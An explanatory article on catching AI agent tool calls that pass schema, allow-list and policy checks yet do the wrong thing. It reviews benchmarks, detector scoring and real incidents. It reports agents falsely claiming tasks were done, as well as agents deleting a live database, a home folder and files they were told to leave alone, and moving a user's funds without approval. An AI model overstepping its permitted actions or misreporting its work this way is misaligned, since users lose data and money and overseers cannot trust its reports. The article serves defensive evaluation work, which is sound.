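# Catching AI agent actions that pass every check and are still wrong

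## What schema checks, allow-lists and policy rules establish

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by acting on other software, for example by looking up a customer's record, issuing a refund, editing a file or changing a row in a database. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, then runs the function and returns the result. A write is a call that changes something outside the agent, such as a booking or a payment, and some writes are hard or impossible to undo.

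Most harnesses test a call before running it. A schema check tests whether the call has the right fields and value types. An allow-list limits which tools, targets or commands the agent may use. Policy rules written in code block actions that the organisation forbids. A call that passes all these tests can still cancel the wrong booking or pay the wrong amount. Such a call is a valid-but-wrong action. Often it also raises no error afterwards, which makes it a silent failure. The agent may well tell the customer that the task succeeded.

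### From a request to a tool call

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes tool calling in five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tool definitions. The model replies with a tool call. The application runs the matching code, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or another call. Each definition contains the tool's name, a prose description of when to use it, and a JSON schema, a machine-readable list of the function's arguments and the form each must take. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, calls and results in order.

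The model outputs each call to the booking system as data, which the application's code then executes. The three standard checks run after the model replies and before the code executes the call.

Suppose a customer writes to an airline: "Please cancel my flight on Thursday and keep the one on Friday." The agent looks up her bookings and gets two records.

| | Thursday's booking | Friday's booking |
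|---|---|---|
| Reference | RX4T7L | PL9C2W |
| Customer | C-2087 | C-2087 |
| Flight | Boston to Chicago, 10 December | Boston to Chicago, 11 December |
| Fare | refundable | refundable |
| Status | confirmed | confirmed |

It then makes this call:

```
{"name": "cancel_booking",
 "arguments": {"booking_id": "PL9C2W",
               "reason": "customer_request"}}
```

PL9C2W is Friday's booking. The customer loses the seat she wanted and keeps the one she was trying to get rid of.

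### What a pass proves

*Gecko* (2026), which describes a simulated environment for testing tool calls, lists the usual rules of a schema check: every required field is present, no undeclared field appears, each value has the declared type, numbers stay within their bounds, and strings match any fixed list, length or pattern. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, puts such rules into a short procedure. It rejects a call if the tool is not in the register of tools, if the call includes an argument the tool does not declare or lacks one it requires, or if any value fails its declared type or range. It allows all other calls.

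The airline's schema might require a booking reference of six capital letters or digits and a reason from a short list. PL9C2W and RX4T7L both fit, as would the reference for a stranger's booking or six characters that match no booking. Passing the check proves that the function can read the call. It doesn't establish whether the booking exists, whose it is or whether anyone asked to cancel it.

Iyer also tested what happens when an agent confuses two tools. Of 400 scripted calls that named one tool but carried the arguments of another, 61 passed, and each was valid for the tool it named. The share that passes depends on how many field names the tools have in common, and it fell to 1.5% on a more realistic catalogue. No schema checker can catch the remaining calls, because they differ from correct calls only in the intention behind them, which the schema does not record.

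An allow-list proves that the agent is using a tool somebody decided it may use. OpenAI offers a setting that limits the model to a subset of its tools for a given request. A list of names alone doesn't check the arguments. On Iyer's benchmark, where 1.0 means stopping every class of bad call without rejecting good ones, a list of tool names scored 0.20 and a plain schema validator scored 0.56. The validator let through every call to an invented tool, since an invented tool has no schema to violate. An allow-list blocks those calls, which is a good reason to run both.

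A list of permitted targets is stricter. The airline could limit the agent to the logged-in customer's bookings, which would stop it from cancelling a stranger's flight. But both flights here are hers, and an agent whose job includes cancelling her bookings needs permission to cancel either one.

The written policy is the set of prose rules the model is told to follow, and the encoded policy is the part of it that code enforces. Suppose the airline's code refuses a cancellation unless the fare is refundable and the flight has not yet left. Friday's booking meets both conditions, so a call to cancel it passes. Provided the code is right, a call that passes breaks none of the encoded rules, but it may still break a rule that exists only in prose or make a mistake that no policy mentions.

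The correct call, with RX4T7L, gets the same results from the same three checks. If the customer had instead asked to cancel Friday and keep Thursday, the records, the rules and the agent's call would all be the same, but the call would be right. A check that ignores the request must give the same verdict in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them however strict it is.

### Why the form is usually right

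Malformed calls used to be a serious problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a feature that enforces schemas and reported that an older GPT-4 model scored below 40% on a test of complex schemas, while a newer model with the feature switched on scored 100%. Training brought the newer model to 93%, and a technique called constrained decoding accounted for the rest of the gain.

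A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally it can pick any token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding first converts the schema into a grammar. After each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, if a field must hold a number, the model cannot start the value with a quotation mark.

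Anthropic's *Strict tool use* documents the same technique for Claude models and says it guarantees a valid tool name and inputs that match the schema. Its example is a booking system with an integer field for passengers, where the model might otherwise supply the word "two" instead of the number 2. Enforcement prevents that error, but it would still accept 2 if three people were travelling. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the current guide to the feature, warns that the results "can still contain mistakes".

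Experiments that score format and correctness separately show that one is a poor guide to the other. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's calls with reference answers. Without schema enforcement, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced perfectly formatted calls, but only 55.5% and 54.5% of them were correct. Enforcing the schema changed neither figure. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma interprets the extra correct calls as ones that were probably already right in substance but badly formatted.

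A schema check can also pass output that leaves out something the task needs. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models on 14 tasks, and enforcing the schema made every model's output 100% valid. One task needed two calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without enforcement, and passed because the schema required at least one call. Another model made both calls but sent an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports a similar problem with optional arguments, in which a schema-valid call left out an optional value the model could have inferred.

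Enforcing a schema can make the content of a call less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every call was valid, whether the prompt only asked for JSON or the decoder enforced the schema, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Of the 104 incorrect calls under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong; one request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid calendar entry of 180 minutes.

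These models are small, so the percentages aren't estimates for the strongest current ones. Chavan's largest model, with four billion parameters, made almost no errors of either kind. But the mask has the same limit at any model size, because it removes only tokens that would break the schema and leaves wrong values that the schema permits.

Stronger models already make few malformed calls. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke bad calls. With an enforced schema, they invented a tool 3 times in 600 attempts, compared with 34 times when they wrote calls as free text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no invalid calls under enforcement, partly because they declined to make any call on 70% and 75% of the prompts. Calls that the harness can't parse don't run, so most of the faulty calls that reach the booking system are well formed but have the wrong meaning.

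### Which errors more rules would catch

It is tempting to answer every wrong action with another rule. Whether that works depends on what the action violated.

Suppose an airline's policy forbids agents from cancelling non-refundable tickets. If the cancellation function itself checks the fare, an agent's attempt to cancel such a ticket returns an error and the booking stands. The existing check has caught the mistake, and the agent can try something else.

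If the rule appears only in the model's instructions, the same call goes through. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this arrangement in τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Its airline tools run any well-formed call, while many of its retail tools check preconditions first. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as the airline agent, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error.

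The airline can close this gap by moving the fare rule out of the prompt and into the harness's code, as Reddy and colleagues did with four of the benchmark's rules. This works only for rules that code can decide from the call's arguments and the current records, such as "No cancellation after departure", and not for rules that depend on legal interpretation or on what counts as a reasonable excuse. Coded rules can also be wrong. In the retail setting, a bug in one of the added rules blocked corrected calls that the tool itself would have accepted.

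The Friday cancellation breaks no written or encoded rule. The airline could add one, such as "never cancel the later of two bookings", but it would also block customers who want to cancel the later one. Whether a cancellation is correct depends on what the customer asked for and the facts of her two bookings, and a general rule fixed in advance contains neither. Code can sometimes compare the date in a request with the date in a record, but customers also write "the earlier one" or "the one I booked by mistake". OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in an argument that the application already has. That would have prevented the error if the customer had clicked on a booking, but she wrote a sentence, so something still has to work out which booking she meant.

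Reddy and colleagues provide some evidence of how many failures coded rules miss. On the 24 airline tasks where none of the added rules ever fired, the agent failed 58 of 120 runs. They also put a schema-based check in front of an agent on 200 multi-step BFCL tasks. The check never fired, and the agent failed about half the tasks, mostly because it made calls in the wrong order or calls that didn't match the state of the system. Bad calls in BFCL usually return an error, so not all of these failures were silent.

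### How to score a detector

Any method for catching actions that are valid but wrong will miss some of them and flag some correct ones. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 cancellations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Wrong actions | Correct actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong actions that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are wrong, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. By definition, the three standard checks together have zero recall on valid-but-wrong actions.

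Precision depends heavily on how common wrong actions are. If only 5 of the 1,000 cancellations were wrong, the same detector would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 4%.

Rules in code need this kind of audit too. Reddy and colleagues compared each call their rules had blocked with the benchmark's correct solution. The cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, all correctly (100% precision). A baggage rule blocked 42, only 2 of them correctly (5% precision). The audit can't measure recall because it doesn't include wrong calls that no rule blocked.

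Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and someone then has to choose the threshold at which to raise an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate wrong actions from correct ones before anyone chooses a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong action scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two wrong actions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong action scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to test whether a model's confidence separates its correct calls from its incorrect ones. AUROC doesn't show how many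 wrong actions will get through at a tolerable number of alarms, so an operator still has to pick a threshold and count them.

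## Deciding which actions count as wrong, and how many get through

In the scoring example, the 50 wrong cancellations out of 1,000 were already known. For real actions, somebody has to identify the wrong ones, and different errors leave different evidence. Comparing the request with the bookings is enough to show that an agent cancelled the wrong day. A refund that the agent promised but never issued leaves no call to inspect, so the error can be found only by checking the customer's account afterwards.

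### Sorting errors by the evidence that exposes them

Lists of tool-use errors often sort them by which part of the call is wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes one such list, ToolScan, which has seven types: too few calls, repeated calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, invented function names and invalid formatting. A schema check and a list of tool names catch the last four. Most wrong calls that pass these checks fall under "wrong argument values", a category that doesn't specify what a detector would have to read to catch them. Sorting errors by the evidence that would expose them is more useful for building a detector.

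| Error | Call | Why it is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | `cancel_booking("PL9C2W")` | The customer asked to cancel Thursday's flight, and this is Friday's | Request, booking records |
| Wrong amount or scope | `issue_refund("RX4T7L", 480)` | The booking covers two travellers at $240 each, and only one is cancelling | Request, fare record |
| Wrong tool | `cancel_booking("RX4T7L")` | The customer asked to move the flight to Saturday | Request, tool descriptions |
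| Missing or stale fact | `refund_charge("CH-2", 49.99)` | The customer reported a duplicate charge, and the agent looked up only CH-1 | Trajectory up to the call |
| Should have asked or stopped | `cancel_booking("RX4T7L")` | The customer wanted to switch to a window seat on the next flight, which has none left | Request, seat map |
| Needed action left undone | `issue_refund("RX4T7L", 240)`, never made | The agent cancelled the booking and promised a refund | Request, agent's reply, final records |

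An error can fit more than one row. If an agent refunds a fare using a price it read before the price changed, it has relied on a stale fact and also sent the wrong amount. The error should count once, under the stale fact, because that is the cause somebody could fix.

An agent may act on the wrong target because it can't find the right one. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, manually reviewed 900 trajectories from three open models and found that models sometimes replaced something they couldn't find with a plausible alternative. In a booking system, an agent that can't find one reservation might cancel another.

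### Acting without the facts, and not acting at all

An agent can issue a correct refund without having found out that the refund is due. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 656 cases for studying this. Each interactive case has a hidden list of facts the agent must establish before it acts, and a program checks the trajectory to see whether it did. A fact counts only if it concerns the right record. For example, reading the amount of one charge doesn't establish the amount of another, even if both are $49.99.

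In the cases that called for a single action, agents that acted did so before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of runs, depending on the model and harness. When they acted with the evidence complete, nine of the ten model-harness combinations got the action right at least 93% of the time.

Some of the early actions may have been right anyway. Lin and colleagues therefore made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, so that the agent couldn't establish what it needed. Three systems still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs they completed. If an agent refunds a charge without confirming that it was a duplicate, and it was one, an operator adding up losses can ignore the refund. But an operator deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised should count it, because the same habit will cause a loss when the charge isn't a duplicate.

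Agents also skip lookups when they only have to answer a question. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, and made the tool return a value that contradicted what a model would probably remember. Soni counted skipping the tool, ignoring its result and adding invented data to the result as separate failures. Another 250 questions needed no tool, and calling one counted as a failure. The best model, Grok-4.3, used the tool properly on 86.33% of the questions that required it. It skipped the tool on 11.8%, ignored the result on 1.7% and invented data on 0.1%. These tasks end in answers, so the figures show how often a wrong fact could enter a later write, not how often agents make wrong writes.

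An omission is harder to catch because there is no call to check. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, had six systems act as personal assistants in simulations that each covered 60 days of a person's life. The systems had to notice and resolve problems such as an insurer demanding a premium that the bank had already paid. They failed in 2,096 of 3,456 attempts, and in 49.5% of the failures the system had obtained all the key facts before the deadline. In one supplier dispute, two systems found a credit memo that conflicted with a record of a full debit. One got confirmation and carried out the approved action in time, while the other noted the conflict and set itself a reminder.

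### Requests with no single right call

Suppose the airline customer has two bookings and writes only "please cancel my flight". Neither cancellation is clearly right, so the agent should ask which flight she means. If the test counts cancelling the Thursday flight as correct, an agent that guesses Thursday passes by luck, and a detector that flags the guess is wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

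Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that test decisions under written policies. They count a response as right if the policy, the question and the facts support it, so a case can have several right decisions, or the right response can be to request more information. One of the benchmarks, PolicyGuardBench, tests whether detectors can tell if a recorded run broke a policy. In its strictest test set, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. Any detector that gives identical inputs the same verdict must therefore disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. The conflicts don't show which labels are wrong, and the inputs may leave out the detail that would settle the question.

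Ambiguous requests therefore need a separate count that treats asking for clarification as correct and guessing as an error, even when the guess turns out well. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes an experiment, NoisyToolBench, in which models that lacked a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In each pair, one task can go ahead, and the other contains a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask. The reason to stop may be visible from the start: a missing value, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes or a lack of suitable tools. It may also emerge during the work, when a tool fails, records contradict each other or a new risk appears. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always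 refusing earns zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly, and 13 models scored below 50%. Gemini's 40.5% failure rate isn't a rate of wrong actions, because a pair also fails when the agent refuses a task it should have done, and about half the pairs ask for a report and involve no write.

Some agents refused a request only after acting on part of it. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and then told the customer that the rebooking had failed. Because the last message looks like a sensible refusal, Liu and colleagues have a model judge the message and also search the trajectory for the write that should not have happened.

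### Comparing the final records with a target

A common way to define the right answer is to specify what the records should look like after the agent finishes. In the airline example, Thursday's booking should be cancelled and Friday's should still be confirmed. τ²-bench replays the agent's actions on a fresh copy of its database and compares the result with the target. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated email, payment, shopping and other personal apps, runs tests on what changed in the apps' data.

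This method accepts any route to the right result, catches omissions, and ignores the agent's own claims of success. But it grades the run as a whole, so if an agent made five writes and the final records are wrong, someone has to search the trajectory for the call that caused the error.

That search should concentrate on writes, the steps that change state. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed trajectories from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each additional deviation in a state-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. If the odds fell by 92%, an agent with an 80% chance of success would drop to about 24% after one such deviation.

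Checking the target state also doesn't show how the agent got there. An agent might cancel a ticket without checking the fare and still pass because the ticket happened to be refundable. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the right final state but breaks the required procedure. They had GPT-5 read successful τ-bench runs and judge whether the agent followed policy in its actions, stated the policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Failing any one of these six conditions makes the success corrupt.

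| Model | Domain | Runs that succeeded | Successes that were corrupt | Corrupt successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 27% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 56% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 38% | 18% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 76% | 52% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 78% | 31% |

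Cao and colleagues' range of 27–78% of successes therefore matches their success rates before and after the six conditions apply. It is not a range for wrong writes. On the airline tasks, forbidden actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most other violations were in what the agent said, such as a misquoted policy or an invented flight detail. If each corrupt run contained about one violation, GPT-5 took a forbidden action in roughly 6% of its airline runs and still reached the right final state.

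Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labeled corrupt and confirmed about 94–95% of them. This supports those labels but does not show how many violations the judge missed.

A narrower measure covers only whether the agent read what it should have before a write. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies runs that skip a required policy check and still end correctly. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies the idea to individual calls. In passing runs by a standard agent, 25.4% of successful airline writes and 47.6% of successful retail writes lacked at least one lookup that the policy required first. These are percentages of writes in passing runs, so they can't be compared directly with the corrupt-success figures.

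### Comparing the call with a reference call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard compares an agent's calls with reference calls written in advance. For the airline customer, the reference would be `cancel_booking("RX4T7L")`, and the comparison would show that the agent chose the wrong booking. This method identifies the wrong argument and doesn't need a working copy of the airline's database.

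Comparing an agent's calls with a reference solution is unreliable when a task has more than one good solution. An agent might move a customer to a later flight by calling a change tool once, or by making a new booking and cancelling the old one. If the reference contains only the change, the comparison marks the other route wrong even when the airline would accept it. It can also mark a call right when the agent guessed the booking number, because the reference call doesn't record what the agent had to find out first. It catches a missing call only if the reference lists every call the task needs.

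Cao and colleagues used this method to check their judge, GPT-5. In 171 cases where GPT-5 labeled an agent's action as forbidden or harmful, they checked whether the agent had made a call that wasn't on the benchmark's list of expected actions, and found one in 155. An extra call only partly confirms the label, because they also found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate alternatives.

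### Building the correct effect before the test

A test author can also start from the rules and build a situation where the permitted and forbidden effects are known. Suppose a company's manual requires staff to use warehouse equipment before ordering more. The author puts a particular monitor in stock and has an employee request it. Any call that creates a purchase order for that monitor then breaks the procedure, whatever the final records look like.

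*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model reads part of a manual, invents a situation with specific names and quantities, and writes checks on which calls must happen, which must not, and in what order. Separately, a model writes a formal description of the same rules. A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for a sequence of calls that the checks allow but the formal description forbids, or the reverse. Each mismatch goes back for repair, and a person steps in only if the repair fails. The method produced 285 tasks, some from manuals of more than 50 pages.

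These checks can catch a skipped approval that a comparison of final records would miss, but not a violation of an unwritten rule. If both models misread the manual in the same way, the solver has no mismatch to find. The hidden fact lists that Lin and colleagues use have a similar limit, because they cover only the evidence that whoever wrote the case thought to require.

### When the answer key is wrong

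All three methods depend on somebody getting the answer right. Xiao and Cai found several cases where the answer was wrong. In RuleArena Tax, the program that computes the reference answers left out an instruction to replace a negative amount with zero. In one case it computed a refund of $387 when the supplied rules led to a payment of $703. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 answers.

Other defects let wrong work pass. In one WorkArena++ task, an agent must leave no more than an hour between scheduled requests, but the evaluator allows 24 hours. A budget task in TheAgentCompany asks the agent to tell managers whether their budgets are sufficient. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the correct totals but the opposite conclusions, and the evaluator gave them full credit. They chose which benchmarks and cases to examine, so their audit shows what can go wrong but doesn't estimate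 how often it does.

τ-bench has had its own problems. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks offers a cleaned subset and notes that some of the original tasks referred to past dates, which made the requested actions impossible. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action. The agent then never got to carry the action out, and sometimes passed by accident as a result. Before blaming a detector for a disagreement with the answer key, it is worth reading a sample of the disagreements.

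### How many wrong actions get through

The studies that count silent errors use different denominators, and their headline percentages look larger than the share of runs affected.

Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's airline failures were silent, meaning that the run ended in a wrong state with no tool error. The agent failed 176 of its 250 runs, so roughly 137 runs, or 55% of the total, failed silently. This count can include runs in which the agent left out a needed write, because a missing write also leaves the database wrong without raising an error.

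*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted false successes, in which the agent reports a task as done when the records show otherwise. It used 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Study | Setting | Rate among failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues: wrong final state, no tool error | Airline, GPT-4o-mini | 78% of 176 | about 55% of 250 |
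| Advani: false success | Airline, eight models | 45% of 393 | about 10% of 1,797 |
| Advani: false success | Retail, eight models | 47% of 895 | about 10% of 4,029 |
| Advani: false success | Telecom, eight models | 3% of 442 | about 0.4% of 4,050 |

Across all three domains, Advani found 616 false successes, or 6.2% of runs. The gap between 55% and 10% on airline tasks has two obvious causes. GPT-4o-mini failed 70% of its runs, while the models in Advani's data failed 22%. Reddy and colleagues also included runs in which the agent admitted it had not finished, which Advani did not count.

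To label the failures, Advani searched each agent's closing message for phrases that suggest completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases that suggest failure or a handover, such as "unable to process". A failed run counts as a false success if the message contains phrases only from the first group. If it contains phrases from both groups or neither, the run counts as ambiguous, as about a fifth of failures did. In a sample of 200 runs that excluded the ambiguous ones, a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

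The label can apply even when the agent's statement is true, because the completion phrases include the bare words "has been". An agent that cancels the wrong booking and accurately writes "your Friday flight has been cancelled" would match. The label also doesn't require a write, so an agent that claims to have processed a refund without calling the refund tool gets the same label as one that sent the money to the wrong card. A check on proposed calls might stop the misdirected refund, but not the false claim, which involves no refund call.

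The same thing happens on AppWorld, where agents finish by recording a status of success or fail. Agents recorded success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status (75.8%). Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes report failure, and about 41% of their 3,510 runs were false successes. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. In a typical false success, the agent made many reads, changed nothing in the user's apps, and then reported that the task was complete.

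Counting false successes also misses some wrong writes. If an agent cancels a flight, fails to rebook it and says so, it has done harm, but the run isn't a false success because the agent reported the failure. The share of runs with a valid-but-wrong action could therefore be higher or lower than Advani's 10%.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can also check and change the state of the phone, and so may notice when a fix hasn't worked. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain with this setup and had just 15 false successes.

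### What is known about the newest models

Newer models still make these errors, but no study here measures what share of a current model's writes pass the standard checks and are wrong. The closest evidence comes from Reddy and colleagues, who used coded policy rules to check GPT-5.2's calls. The rules blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 airline runs (17%). Some of those blocks may have been mistaken, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

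Lin and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In single-action cases where the agent acted, Opus 5 acted before the evidence was complete in 39% to 43% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46% to 50%. Both scored 94% or more when they only had to judge a proposed action from a fixed description. They could usually tell whether an action was justified when given the facts, but they often didn't gather all the facts themselves before acting.

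In the assistant simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Astra resolved 61.6% of the problems and Anthropic's Fable resolved 36.1%. The two figures are hard to compare because Astra ran in a different harness from the other systems. The unresolved problems are mostly omissions and missed deadlines, so they are weak evidence of how often either model changes the wrong record.

### Why benchmark rates don't carry over to deployment

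The simplest reason is the mix of tasks. Benchmark tasks are chosen to be hard enough to separate models. If one in five of an airline's conversations resembled a τ²-bench task and the rest involved no write, a 10% rate on the benchmark would become 2% of conversations, even if the agent behaved identically. The choice of tasks can also change the size of an effect within a single benchmark. Reddy and colleagues' coded rules raised success by 12.4 percentage points across all 50 airline tasks, but by 30 points on eight tasks where the errors those rules target were common.

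The harness can also affect which cases a model fails. Lin and colleagues ran each model in two harnesses on the same 570 interactive cases. The Qwen model's overall success rates were within three percentage points, but it passed 134 of the cases in only one harness. A company that puts the same model into its own harness could therefore see different errors even if the overall success rate stays about the same.

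Real tools can also report errors less reliably than simulated ones. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) sent deliberately altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. When a service had stated a constraint in machine-readable form, it returned a proper error in all 111 cases. When the constraint appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently, for example by returning an empty result that looked like a search with no matches. Agents noticed these failures 12% of the time, and 41% of the time they told the user that something didn't exist when it did. A benchmark whose tools report every bad value will produce few agent errors of this kind.

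Production systems have sources of failure that benchmarks usually hold constant. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied silent failures in a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight model providers. The causes included platform quirks, mistaken design assumptions and errors that one component suppressed before they reached another. In the cases Wu considers most dangerous, the model turned an error into a plausible story and sent it to the user. Calculating a failure rate from such incidents also requires a count of the actions that went right.

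## What incident reports show

Incident reports describe systems in real use, so they can show which checks a harmful call passed there. Most come from the person who lost the data, and outsiders can rarely inspect the logs. Few reports include everything someone building a detector needs to know: what the user asked for, what call ran, which checks it passed, whether an instruction forbade it, what first revealed the error and what could have revealed it sooner.

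### A live database mistaken for a disposable one

In July 2026 a developer connected a Claude Opus 5 agent directly to the live database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the developer's Reddit post, says the agent had permission to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The agent was using Prisma, which changes a database's structure through saved scripts called migrations.

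Some Prisma commands need a scratch database, known as a shadow database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent gave it the address of the live one. In shortened form, the command was:

```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url <live database>
```

The reset affected all 22 tables. Two disappeared completely because the project's outdated migrations didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

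The command was well formed, the address belonged to a real database, and the developer had given the agent access to it. Neither account mentions an instruction against the command. A list of permitted databases would have had to include this one, since the agent's job was to repair it. The agent mistakenly put the database's address in an argument meant for something disposable. Comparing that argument with the known address of the live database would have caught the error before the command ran.

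A list of dangerous commands could easily have missed this one, because "diff" sounds like a harmless comparison. About two weeks before the incident made the news, Prisma (2026) announced that its safety checkpoint for AI now covered `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`, a command whose risk is clear from its name.

Madden (2026) argues in a Prisma blog post, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, that such losses are failures of the tool and not really of the agent. This is partly fair, since a person who typed the same address would have lost the same tables. But the agent chose the address, and a safer database tool wouldn't stop it from choosing the wrong booking or customer.

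Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a similar loss, in which an agent ran a Prisma command that automatically used the production database address from a settings file in its working folder. Wisp had restricted its automated production pipeline to two safe Prisma commands, but the agent was working outside that pipeline, in a separate session. The same command would have done no damage if the file had contained a local address, so a reviewer who saw only the command could not have told whether it was safe.

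### Doing more than the task required

In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up packages in an old code repository. Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, dates the user's post to 8 December. A repost, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, gives the command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The `rm` command deletes every folder it names without asking for confirmation. The first three are plausible targets for a clean-up. The last, `~/`, is the user's home folder, which contains the desktop, documents and stored passwords. The user found out when the files were gone, and Claude then identified the command from the log. An allow-list that permits `rm` by name would let the command through, but a rule limiting deletions to the repository would have blocked it.

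A case from September 2026 would have been harder to stop that way. A developer asked Claude Code to refresh a "mirror", a copy of a project used for testing fixes. The agent found that the existing script couldn't do this, so it wrote its own, which began by deleting the old copy. Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. It logged 55,550 deleted files, 48,218 of them from the live project.

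The developer had told the agent to leave the live files alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The agent broke that instruction because its script treated the links as ordinary folders. It had chosen the right folder to delete, so checking the folder's name would not have caught the error without also checking where the links led. A trial run that counted files without deleting them would have found more than seven times as many as the mirror held.

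Someone checking the project afterwards could also have wrongly concluded that the files were intact. The script damaged the local records of Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names after it had lost the files' contents. The developer had no current copy elsewhere.

All the numbers in this case come from the developer. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the original Reddit post has been deleted.

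Similar reports exist for other companies' agents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex describes losing about 240 GB from folders outside the project after asking the agent to move some downloaded source code to another drive.

Reports of wrong amounts are much harder to find. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, includes one. A user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency trading position. The agent wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, from the user's spot wallet to their futures wallet. The user had not approved the transfer, which took nearly the whole available balance. Both wallets belonged to the user, so a list of permitted accounts might well have allowed it. To catch the error, a check would have had to compare the amount with what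 closing the position required.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

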